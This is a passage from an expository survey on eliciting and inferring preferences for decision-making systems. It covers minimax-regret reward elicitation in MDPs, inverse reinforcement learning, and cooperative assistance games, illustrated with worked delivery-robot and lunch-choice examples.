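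Now the robot asks its owner whether the short route costs at most 5. If the owner says no, the long route is better and the regret falls to zero. If the owner says yes, the largest losses are 3(1 − q) and 2q, which are equal at q = 0.6. The robot should now take the short route with probability 0.6, and the limit on its regret falls by almost half, to 1.2. Either answer reduces the limit without the owner stating the exact cost.

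### Why step-by-step planning overstates the regret

Planning programs usually solve an ordinary MDP by dynamic programming. They find the best action for each state at the last step, then use those results for the step before, and so on back to the start. This is fast because the program handles one step at a time. Computing regret in the same way would let the opponent choose the most damaging reward at each step, so it could use a different reward function every time, even though the true one stays the same throughout.

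Suppose the robot makes ten trips and compares two fixed plans. One takes the long route every time, and the other takes the short route three times and the long route seven times. If the short route costs 10, the mixed plan loses 3 × 7 = 21 on its short trips. If the short route is free, the mixed plan loses 7 × 3 = 21 on its long trips. Only one of these losses can occur, so the mixed plan's maximum regret is 21. The plan that always takes the long route has a maximum regret of 30.

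A step-by-step calculation adds up the worst loss on each trip. For the mixed plan, it assumes that the short route costs 10 on the three trips that use it and nothing on the other seven, for a total of 42. It still gives 30 for taking the long route every time, so the program would choose that plan. The calculation would be correct if the cost could change independently between trips, for instance because of traffic, but it is too pessimistic when the unknown is a user's fixed preference.

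### Master problem and subproblem

To keep the reward function fixed, Regan and Boutilier planned for all the steps at once and used constraint generation, as in the search through billions of cars. The opponent can choose from infinitely many reward functions, but the most damaging one always sets every reward to its upper or lower bound. With 50 rewards, that still leaves 2⁵⁰ possibilities, more than a thousand trillion. The program therefore starts with a short list of the opponent's possible choices, each pairing a reward function with the best policy for it, and alternates between two calculations.

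The program solves a master problem to find the policy with the smallest regret against the listed choices, then a subproblem to find the choice that gives this policy the greatest regret. As with products, it extends the list until the two regret values are equal.

For the robot, the list might begin with a cost of zero for the short route. The best policy against this choice always takes the short route and has zero regret. The subproblem then finds that a cost of 10 would cause a regret of 7, so the program adds this cost to the list. Against both choices, the best policy takes the short route with probability 0.3 and has a regret of 2.1. No other cost causes a larger regret, so the program stops.

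The master problem is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas and no variables restricted to whole numbers, so standard software can solve it quickly. The subproblem is much harder because the opponent chooses the rewards and the rival policy together. The rival's value therefore multiplies an unknown reward by an unknown frequency, making the formula nonlinear. Regan and Boutilier represented the rival's choice of action in each state with variables that must be 0 or 1, and solved the result as a mixed integer program. In *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a research proposal with the same title as the earlier paper, Regan reported that this exact method was effective only for MDPs with fewer than ten states. The server problem has 90 states, far too many for this method.

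One faster method drops the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1 and uses the rewards from this easier problem to estimate the regret. Another alternates between finding the best rival policy for fixed rewards and finding the rewards that make the regret against a fixed rival largest. This second method can stop at the wrong answer. For example, if the robot takes the short route half the time and the calculation starts with a cost of 0, the best rival always takes the short route. The regret against that rival is largest at a cost of 0, so the calculation stops at a regret of 1.5. The true maximum is 3.5, at a cost of 10. Regan found that both methods had low errors in practice but had no bound on those errors. A program that uses either method can therefore report a limit on the user's loss that is too low.

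### Experiments with bound queries

The program asked bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b was the midpoint of the current bounds. It chose the state and action with one of two strategies from product configuration. One was halving the largest gap. The other was the current-solution strategy, which now multiplies the width of the bounds by the visitation frequency, using the recommended policy or the opponent's policy, whichever visits more often:

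score(s, a) = (upper bound − lower bound) × the larger of f(s, a) and g(s, a)

Here f is the recommended policy and g is the opponent's. In the example with states A and B, a 1-point gap in the reward for staying in B scores 9 and the same gap in the reward for the move scores 1. The program would therefore query the reward for staying in B. It would ignore a state that neither policy reaches, however wide the bounds.

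Regan and Boutilier tested the strategies on 20 random MDPs with 50 rewards each. With the current-solution strategy, the minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point the program had found a policy that was certain to be optimal, although Regan noted that the rewards were still very uncertain. Halving the largest gap also worked well but took about twice as many queries.

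Two queries narrow a reward's range to a quarter of its initial width, so fewer than 100 answers could not determine 50 rewards precisely. The answers were enough because most of the remaining uncertainty did not affect which policy was best. The result may be weaker elsewhere, since Regan and Boutilier generated these MDPs at random and a real problem could have more policies of nearly equal value.

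Regan reported that elicitation based on minimax regret was also effective in the server problem. He and Boutilier found minimax regret much better than maximin for choosing questions.

Regan and Boutilier simulated all the answers from a true reward function, without errors. This is a fair test for the server problem, where the answers would come from a calculation, but it gives little evidence of how a person would cope with 100 questions about the exact size of a reward. Regan listed the lack of a human user as a disadvantage of the server problem, because he could not use it to study which questions people can answer.

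### Maximin and percentile alternatives

Most earlier work on MDPs with imprecise parameters used maximin and concentrated on uncertain transition probabilities. Those models can be solved by planning step by step, assuming the worst probabilities at each step. This approach does not extend to imprecise rewards, but in 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum found a different method for maximin with unknown rewards, which uses linear programming and constraint generation. Maximin is much easier to compute than minimax regret because the opponent picks only the rewards that make the recommended policy look worst, and does not also choose a rival policy.

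In the route example, maximin picks the long route because its cost of 3 is the best guarantee available. It still does so after the owner says that the short route costs at most 5, and switches only when that upper bound falls below 3. With the bound at 5, minimax regret already favours the short route, with probability 0.6.

Maximin is also a poor guide to which questions to ask. A robot that follows the maximin policy never takes the short route, so its visitation frequency there is zero, and it already knows the cost of the long route. If it scored questions only by its own policy's visitation frequencies, every question would score zero. The minimax regret calculation includes a rival policy that takes the short route, which gives the robot a reason to ask about that route. Regan and Boutilier (2010) made the general point in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using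 Nondominated Policies* that a policy's regret, unlike its worst-case value, puts an upper bound on how much the policy could improve with more information about the rewards.

A program with a probability distribution over the parameters can use a less extreme rule. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion that balances optimistic and pessimistic views. The planner chooses a confidence level, such as 95 percent, and looks for the policy that guarantees the highest value with at least that probability. Suppose the short route costs 2 with probability 0.97 and 10 with probability 0.03. The short route is better than the long route at the 95 percent level, where its guaranteed cost is 2, but worse at 99 percent, where its guaranteed cost is 10.

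This criterion ignores how bad the remaining cases are. At 95 percent, the robot would take the short route even if the unlikely cost were 1,000. Minimax regret has the opposite fault of giving full weight to very improbable costs. The percentile approach also requires a prior, which the Toronto group wanted to avoid, and is tractable only for particular distributions, such as Gaussian rewards. Like the Toronto group, Delage and Mannor were interested in gathering information, and they proposed a method for deciding when to spend money, time or computation on reducing the uncertainty.

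### Computational hardness and nondominated policies

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, so the difficulty of the subproblem is not specific to one algorithm. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow. They proposed algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. They also studied the alternative of minimising a weighted combination of the mean and variance of the regret, which again needs a probability distribution.

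One favourable condition is a small number of nondominated policies, meaning policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. They resemble the viable strategies in the Stanford program. Those strategies stayed few because only one utility varied at a time, whereas an imprecise-reward MDP has many unknown rewards at once.

Suppose the robot has a medium route that joins the short one halfway and costs 1 + c/2. The short route is cheapest when c is below 2, the medium route when c is between 2 and 4, and the long route when c is above 4, so all three are nondominated. A scenic route that always costs 4 is dominated, since the long route is cheaper at every value of c.

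The opponent picks a reward function and then the best policy for it, so the rival policy is always nondominated. If the program has a list of all the nondominated policies, it can solve the subproblem without integer variables. For each policy on the list, it solves a small linear program to find the rewards that give that policy the greatest advantage over the current recommendation. The opponent then chooses the policy with the largest advantage.

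In 2010, Regan and Boutilier compared this method with their earlier one on random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions. The new method took roughly a tenth of the time. They also tried Xu and Mannor's proposal to put all the nondominated policies into one large linear program. This took more than 100 seconds for MDPs with over 1,000 nondominated policies, and even some of these small MDPs had that many.

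### Finding the policies

The program must first find the nondominated policies, which the 2010 paper does with an algorithm called πWitness. The algorithm starts a list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It then considers small changes to the policies on its list, such as taking a different action once in one state and following the old policy afterwards. For each change, it searches for a "witness", a possible reward function under which the changed policy is better than every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward function to the list. Regan and Boutilier proved that an incomplete list always has a witness, so the list is complete when none remains.

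The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, constraints on the reward and nondominated policies. This does not contradict the hardness result, because the number of nondominated policies can itself grow enormously. It depended mostly on how many separate numbers the reward function contained, as Regan and Boutilier found by varying these numbers in random MDPs with 64 states. Each state had six yes-or-no features, and the reward was a sum of terms for one to four of them:

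| Features that affect the reward | Numbers in the reward function | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states had much less effect. With two features in the reward, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64. Large problems are therefore feasible if the reward depends on only a few features, while a small problem in which every state and action has its own unknown reward may be infeasible.

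An incomplete list of policies can still be useful. Let ε be the largest gap in value, over all possible reward functions, between the best policy on the full list and the best policy on the shorter one. If the robot leaves out the medium route, ε is 0.5. The gap is largest when c is 3, because the medium route then costs 2.5 and the other two cost 3. Regan and Boutilier proved that the minimax regret computed from the shorter list is at most ε too low, and that the recommended policy's true maximum regret is at most 2ε above the lowest possible.

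In tests on MDPs with 256 states, five actions and six numbers in the reward function, a list of only 500 policies was enough to bring the error below 2 percent of the minimax regret. The program took almost two hours to find these policies, but it could do that before the interview. During the interview, it computed the minimax regret in less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to choose each question while the user waited.

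Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, developed a method orders of magnitude faster than πWitness by replacing the linear programs with a direct condition for the rewards at which a policy is optimal. The running time became linear in the number of nondominated policies, but that number stayed the same. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition of regret for a finite collection of MDPs, which may differ in their transition probabilities and starting states as well as their rewards.

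### Updating the list during an interview

A fixed short list may have too large an error for the program to identify the optimal policy, and some of its policies become useless as the user answers questions. If the owner says that the short route costs more than 5, the short and medium routes are no longer optimal for any possible cost. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) proposes replacing such policies after each answer with new ones that matter under the remaining reward functions.

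To decide which policies to add, they needed to find where the list's error was largest, which πWitness could not do. Their new algorithm divides the possible reward functions into regions according to which listed policy is best. The error within each region is always largest at one of its corners, so the algorithm needs to check only the corners. With just the short and long routes on the list, the regions are the costs from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 10, and the corners are 0, 3 and 10. The error is 0.5 at a cost of 3 and zero at the other two. The algorithm therefore adds the best policy for a cost of 3, which is the medium route.

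The largest remaining error gives a guaranteed bound at every stage. In random MDPs with 128 states and six or eight numbers in the reward function, the error fell to well under 1 percent of its initial level after 500 policies. The new algorithm was also faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the number of unknown rewards increased.

### A test with an assistant for people with dementia

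Regan and Boutilier tried the updating method on a version of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. Practitioners had found its rewards difficult to set by hand. The system has to balance finishing the task against the person's independence, and caregivers may weigh the two differently.

The test used a general task with 14 steps. At any time, the system could wait, give one of five prompts of increasing intrusiveness, or call the caregiver. A more intrusive prompt was more likely to help the person reach the next step, but all prompts became less effective as the delay grew. A person who had already failed to respond to a prompt was also less likely to succeed with the next prompt. The state recorded the number of completed steps, the delay on the current step and whether a prompt had failed.

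The reward was the sum of four parts: a large bonus for finishing, a small bonus for each completed step, a small penalty for delay and a penalty for the prompt. It had only 12 unknown numbers, although the MDP had 3,012 combinations of states and actions. Regan and Boutilier restricted the list to less than 5 percent of the nondominated policies so the program could compute each regret within a second. They also assumed a user would take ten seconds to answer a question, which gave the program time to update the list. The table shows how the guaranteed limit on regret fell during the interview.

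| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until the limit fell to 20% of its initial level | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stuck at about 18% after 40 questions | Optimal policy after about 60 questions |

The limit is the computed regret plus the largest possible error of the list. The fixed list's policy may therefore have been much better than 18 percent suggests, but the program could not prove it. With updating, the error also fell to zero, so the policy the program found was provably optimal.

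Sixty questions amount to five for each unknown number, compared with fewer than two in the random MDPs of 2009. A plausible reason is that each number here affects many states. For example, the penalty for a prompt applies at every step of the task, so it usually matters. An additive reward function has far fewer unknown numbers, but the program may need a more precise value for each.

The experiment also simulated these answers, generating the true rewards and their initial bounds much as in the random MDPs. The program could compute its recommendations fast enough for a conversation with a caregiver, but no caregiver took part, so the experiment did not test whether one would answer 60 questions consistently.

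### Questions that people could answer

A bound query may mean little to a caregiver, who would have to say whether the penalty for a gentle prompt is more than 2 even though rewards have no natural unit. She first needs a fixed comparison, as Braziunas and Boutilier had found for the parts of a product. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed what they described as "decision-theoretically sound" methods for eliciting additive rewards, and tested them on server allocation and assistive technology.

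The program can also ask the caregiver to compare two courses of events, which does not require her to choose a unit or name a number. She may prefer two gentle prompts to one call for help, if the result is otherwise the same. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the penalty for a call is then at least twice the penalty for a gentle prompt. Like the answer to a bound query, this answer places a linear constraint on the rewards, and the program can use it in the same calculations.

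Regan thought that users would find such comparisons easier than comparing whole policies, which would require imagining everything that might happen. But a realistic course of events contains many irrelevant details, so Regan and Boutilier suggested summarizing it by counting only what affects the reward, such as prompts and minutes of delay. Regan also planned to accept "I don't know" as an answer, as Boutilier and colleagues had suggested for products.

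In 2013, Weng and Zanuttini dropped the numerical questions in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*. Their program starts with only a ranking of the rewards from worst to best, and it asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it searches for a policy.

The program could also learn about the rewards by observing behaviour. A caregiver who regularly waits before giving a prompt reveals something about how she values independence. If her policy is optimal for her, each action she takes implies linear constraints on the rewards. Regan proposed adding these constraints before or during an interview. If the program could also request a demonstration, it would have to decide which behaviour to observe, and Regan left open how it should decide.

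## Inferring a utility function from observed choices

Regan's idea of learning from a caregiver's behaviour had a precedent at Stanford. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, showed how a program could infer a person's utility function from her past decisions, without asking her anything. They assumed that she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility and that the program has the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. Each past decision then rules out some of the utility functions she might have.

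Inferring a utility function from observed choices is useful when nobody can interview the person. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) was a student project at Aalborg University that built on the Stanford method. Its examples were a company that wants to know consumers' tastes before a marketing campaign and a computer game that adapts to its player.

### Decisions as constraints

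If a person takes decision d when she could have taken e, the expected utility of d must be at least as high as that of e:

Σ [P(o | d) − P(o | e)] × u(o) ≥ 0

The probabilities are known numbers, so this is a linear constraint on the utilities. The program adds one such constraint for every option she rejected.

For example, a woman has lunch either at a café that always serves soup or at a canteen that serves her favourite dish on some days and pasta on the others. The favourite dish has utility 1 and going hungry has utility 0. The program doesn't know the utility of soup, x, or of pasta, y, and initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. On the first day, the canteen has a 40 percent chance of serving the favourite dish, and she goes to the café. Therefore:

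x ≥ 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × y

On a graph with axes x and y, the possible utility functions fill a square. The constraint's boundary is a straight line across the square, and only the functions in the triangle on one side satisfy the constraint. The triangle covers 30 percent of the square, so observing one lunch choice rules out 70 percent of the possible functions.

The next day, the canteen has a 60 percent chance of serving the favourite dish. She would go to the café again under two thirds of the remaining functions, so the program predicts the café with probability 2/3. If she goes to the canteen instead, that decision adds a second constraint, x ≤ 0.6 + 0.4y.

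| Decisions observed | Functions remaining | Mean utility of soup | Mean utility of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Café at 40% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Café at 40%, canteen at 60% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Each lunch choice is like an answer to a standard gamble, with real consequences instead of imagined ones. However, the program cannot choose which gamble she faces. When the canteen is certain to serve her favourite dish, anyone with these preferences would go there, so the program learns nothing from seeing her do so.

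The program can start with any prior over the utility functions, including one learned from other people's utilities, as Chajewska and Koller had proposed the year before. It sets the probability of every function that violates a constraint to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function* (Lei, 2020) used the same scheme for influence diagrams, which are compact graphs of a decision problem.

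The remaining area is easy to calculate with two unknown utilities, but with dozens, the region has too many dimensions and faces for an exact calculation. The 2001 method therefore samples utility functions from the region with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. In a simple version, the algorithm starts from a utility function that satisfies all the constraints and repeatedly tries a small random change. It rejects any change that violates a constraint and accepts the others with a probability that depends on the prior. After many steps, the functions it has visited approximate the posterior distribution. The program can then work out what a person with each sampled function would do next and count how often each decision comes up.

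Chajewska and colleagues had to assume that the person was not making similar inferences about the program. If each side bases its decisions on a prediction of the other's, the predictions can form an endless cycle.

### Decisions that the program never sees

A strategy can include choices for situations that never arise. Suppose a patient takes a test and the result is negative. The program has no record of whether she would have had an operation after a positive result, even though her decision to take the test depended partly on that.

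After a positive result, waiting might lead to recovery with probability 0.3 and chronic pain with probability 0.7, while an operation might lead to recovery with probability 0.8 and disability with probability 0.2. A rational patient would choose the option with the higher expected utility. The expected utility after a positive result is therefore the maximum of two sums, and a constraint containing a maximum is no longer linear.

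The Stanford method replaces the maximum with an upper and a lower bound, as Hansen and colleagues explained. For the upper bound, it gives each outcome the highest probability it has under either action, and for the lower bound the lowest:

upper bound = 0.8 × u(recovery) + 0.7 × u(pain) + 0.2 × u(disability)
lower bound = 0.3 × u(recovery)

Both bounds are linear. The program then requires only that the upper bound for the decision she took is at least as high as the lower bound for the decision she rejected. This constraint never excludes her true utility function, but the bounds can be very loose. If recovery has a utility of 1, pain 0.5 and disability 0.4, the operation has an expected utility of 0.88. Its lower bound is 0.3 and its upper bound is 1.23, which is higher than the utility of the best possible outcome.

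As a result, the program keeps some functions that could not explain the patient's behaviour. The Stanford method relies on the prior to pick out likely ones. FLUF, a method from Aalborg, needs no prior. Functions near the edge of the constraints are more likely to be included only because the bounds are loose, so FLUF chooses the function at the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the constraints. After the first lunch in the café example, this rule would give soup a utility of 0.78 and pasta 0.22, compared with means of 0.80 and 0.33 under the uniform prior.

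Hansen and colleagues instead used the observed decisions to guess what the person would have done in the unobserved cases, then treated the whole strategy as observed. In their experiments, this predicted behaviour more accurately than FLUF and needed fewer observations. However, a wrong guess can exclude the true utility function, which the loose bounds cannot do.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

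In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell at Berkeley posed the same problem for MDPs and called it inverse reinforcement learning. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines this as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning instead uses observed rewards to find a good policy.

If the observed policy is optimal, it must be worth at least as much as every rival. With f and g as the visitation frequencies of the observed policy and a rival, this means:

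Σ [f(s, a) − g(s, a)] × r(s, a) ≥ 0

This is the constraint from the café example with visitation frequencies in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities. Each rival policy adds one constraint, but the program needs to check only the rivals that differ from the observed policy in a single state.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these constraints, since every policy is then optimal. Many useful reward functions also satisfy them. Ng and Russell chose among them heuristically, using a linear program that maximizes the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best actions, minus a penalty for large rewards.

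In the delivery robot example from the previous section, the heuristic ignores the remaining uncertainty about the short route's cost. The long route costs 3, and the short route has an unknown cost c between 0 and 10. The robot's owner walks the same routes and always takes the short one, so c must be at most 3. The heuristic picks c = 0 because that maximizes the margin 3 − c. With a uniform prior, the conditioning method would instead leave every cost between 0 and 3 equally likely.

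The difference matters when a new option appears. The medium route, which costs 1 + c/2, is better than the short one if c is above 2. If the robot assumed c = 0, it would be certain that the short route is best. If it used the full distribution, it would give the medium route a one-in-three chance of being better, and could work out whether to ask its owner.

Inverse reinforcement learning, however, often has a different purpose. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr 2024), lecture slides by one of the designers of the Stanford elicitation program, gives the aim as behaviour about as good as the expert's. His example is riding a bicycle, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe as a reward function. If the learner only has to ride in the same conditions, it may not matter which suitable reward function it finds. The choice matters more when the learner must act in a new situation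 or advise a person on a decision she hasn't faced before.

### Which choices reveal the most

Behaviour is more informative when the person is unsure what will happen, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. The paper considers someone who sees some evidence and makes a choice between two options, such as whether to convict a defendant. Suppose convicting an innocent person has a loss of K and acquitting a guilty one has a loss of 1. If the defendant is guilty with probability p, convicting is at least as good when:

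(1 − p) × K ≤ p × 1

If a juror always knew who was guilty, she would convict the guilty and acquit the innocent whatever the value of K, so an observer could not tell whether she considers a wrongful conviction twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal or a hundred times as bad. If she is uncertain and convicts only when the probability of guilt, p, is at least 0.95, then K must be 0.95/0.05 = 19. Uncertain evidence lets the observer infer how strong her preferences are, as the lottery does in a standard gamble.

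The observer must still know how probable the juror thinks guilt is. Suppose she is overconfident, and treats evidence that justifies a probability of 0.8 as if it justified 0.95. An observer who uses the correct probability would calculate that K is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and conclude that she worries much less about convicting innocent people than she does.

More observations of the same kind do not always determine the utilities either. Suppose the program watches the woman at lunch for years and finds that she switches from the café to the canteen when the chance of the favourite dish reaches exactly 50 percent. Then x = 0.5 + 0.5y. Soup could be worth 0.5 and pasta 0, or soup 0.9 and pasta 0.8. Watching her choose between these two places again cannot show which is right. The program would have to see a different choice, such as whether she takes pasta for certain or risks going hungry for a chance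 of the favourite dish.

### Inconsistent choices

All these constraints assume that the person makes no mistakes. Suppose the woman had gone to the canteen when the favourite dish had a 40 percent chance and to the café when it had a 60 percent chance. Then x ≤ 0.4 + 0.6y and x ≥ 0.6 + 0.4y. The only solution is x = y = 1, which makes soup and pasta as good as her favourite dish. Under this function she would be indifferent between the two places every day, so it cannot be used to predict where she will go.

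In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) wrote that real decision makers are rarely consistent, and that existing methods may therefore find only a trivial utility function. They instead treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms learns from a whole set of observations at once. The other adapts as new observations arrive, which suits a person whose preferences change. In their tests, both converged towards the true function even with very few observations.

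Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, combines an allowance for mistakes with a probability distribution over reward functions. It assumes that better actions are more likely, but that any action is possible:

P(a | s, r) is proportional to exp(α × Q(s, a, r))

Q(s, a, r) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if r is the reward function. The number α describes how reliably the person chooses the best action. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α increases she makes fewer mistakes. In the limit, the method applies the same strict constraints as the Stanford method.

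With α = 1, the owner takes the short route with probability 0.88 if its cost is 1, 0.50 if it is 3 and 0.12 if it is 5. Seeing her take it once makes a cost of 5 about 7 times less likely relative to a cost of 1, but doesn't rule it out. If she takes it on three trips, the factor is about 400. A single mistake can no longer eliminate her true reward function, and later observations can correct its effect.

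Ramachandran and Amir also sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. They proved that a learner can maximize expected value by following the optimal policy for the mean reward function. The Stanford elicitation program had similarly replaced each uncertain utility with its mean.

Choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards in this model, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the action probabilities unchanged. An owner who usually takes the short route might care a lot about the difference between the routes and choose somewhat carelessly, or care half as much and choose more carefully. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, so separating them requires a prior or a fixed value of α.

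*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) explicitly treats the inference as preference elicitation, although its method uses observed behaviour rather than answers to questions. It generalises the 2007 method by putting a prior on the person's policy as well as on her reward function, and estimates the two jointly. A second version of the model also estimates the rewards she received along the way. The discount factor can be unknown too, which adds another ambiguity because a person who declines a later reward may not value it much or may simply be impatient.

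Their program can use the results to find a policy that satisfies the person's preferences better than her own policy does. For example, if the short route costs 1.6 and α is 1, the owner takes the long route on about one trip in five, which costs her an extra 1.4 each time. A robot that infers the costs correctly can always take the short route, saving an average of 0.28 per trip. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found policies that were significantly better for the observed agent than its actual policy.

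The improvement depends on the form of the utility function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis noted that a discounted sum of rewards is only one possible assumption. In their example, someone collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and her utility might be the logarithm of the number of coins if she gets out, and zero otherwise. She would then rather leave with four coins for certain than have an even chance of leaving with one or ten. A program that counts one point per coin would classify her choice as a mistake, because the gamble yields 5.5 coins on average, and would take risks that she does not want.

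### Systematic mistakes

Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone might set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and go in, although she had planned not to. If this happens every week, a program that allows only for random errors will infer that she prefers doughnuts.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, 2015) proposed models that infer biases and false beliefs along with preferences. Such a model can explain the detour as temptation. She would choose the café from a distance, but the doughnut seems more valuable when it is close. The model can also attribute a walk to a closed restaurant to a false belief about its opening hours. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also attributed them to systematic deviations from optimal behaviour. This supports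 the model as an account of how people interpret one another, but doesn't show that their interpretations are correct.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can never separate preferences from mistakes. They described a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward function into actions. Different combinations can produce exactly the same actions in every situation. The owner who always takes whichever route costs less is compatible with at least three:

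| What the owner wants | How she chooses | What the robot should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Low costs | Always picks the best route | Take the cheaper route |
| High costs | Always picks the worst route | Take the more expensive route |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Either |

More data cannot help, because all three combinations predict the same behaviour however many of her route choices the robot observes. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The combinations in the table are about as simple as a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person would have to describe her preferences and her biases separately, so it is probably more complex.

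They concluded that an observer needs additional assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observing behaviour. Some are easy to accept. Hardly anyone would believe that the owner wants high costs and always fails to get them. But ruling that out does not determine whether the doughnut was a treat or a lapse, and an adviser would be right to help her avoid the shop only if it was a lapse.

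Asking her still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she would rather have gone to the café, the program must still decide whether to trust that statement or what she does every week.

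## What AI safety research reused and what it built anew

One model can cover learning from either answers to questions or everyday actions, since both are behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a model as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making a robot act on the values of the people around it. Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game.

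Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot watch a person and adopt the reward function it infers. First, if the person wants coffee, the robot would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get hers. Second, making coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than showing it where the spare supplies are or letting it ask what the steam button does.

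### The assistance game and the elicitation model

The game has two players, a person and a robot. At the start, a reward parameter θ, which describes what the person wants, is drawn at random. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning about θ, and the person benefits from teaching the robot.

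Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, the type of model Boutilier used for elicitation in 2002. The POMDP's hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, so 100 world states and ten values of θ give 1,000 hidden states. The planner chooses the robot's action and a rule that gives the person's action for each value of θ. If the person has three possible actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, so the problem can still be very hard. But it is much easier than a general cooperative game, in which each player may have a history of private observations.

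The two models have most of their parts in common:

| | *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine doesn't know | The user's utility function | The reward parameter θ |
| What the machine can do | Ask a question or take a final decision | Take any action available in the world |
| What it learns from | Answers | The person's actions |
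| How the person behaves | Answers with fixed error rates | Follows a policy that is part of the solution |
| Cost of learning | A penalty for each question, and delay | Reward lost while teaching and learning |
| What the machine maximises | The user's expected utility | The person's expected reward |

The elicitation model is in effect a special case of the assistance game. Suppose the robot can only ask questions, each with a fixed penalty, or make a final decision, and the person can only answer yes or no, with fixed error rates. The robot's problem is then Boutilier's POMDP.

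### A person who can teach

The main novelty of the assistance game is that the person can change her behaviour because a robot is learning from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed the effect with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

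Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to maximise her immediate reward concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one item of each kind, her immediate reward is 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

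Making one of each is her best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, she should act as if the robot weren't there. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3. The example therefore proves that an expert's ordinary behaviour can be the wrong demonstration, but gives little idea of how much that matters.

The advantage was clearer in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered the robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then had to collect rewards by itself from a random starting point. In one example, the ordinary expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the teacher visited both areas of high reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, which depended on either three or ten features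 of the map. In both cases, the robot had lower regret after the instructive demonstration, even though it used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching.

The result also depended on how reliable the robot expected the person to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions lead to the same path, so the person's demonstration can't show which one is hers. Regret was lowest when the expected reliability was between these extremes.

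After the demonstration, the robot acts on the mean of θ, a rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived from Ramachandran and Amir's work. This mean depends on the scale of each possible reward function, as do the averages that Boutilier analysed in 2003. The office example fixes the scale by convention, making the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1, much as a standard gamble fixes it with anchors.

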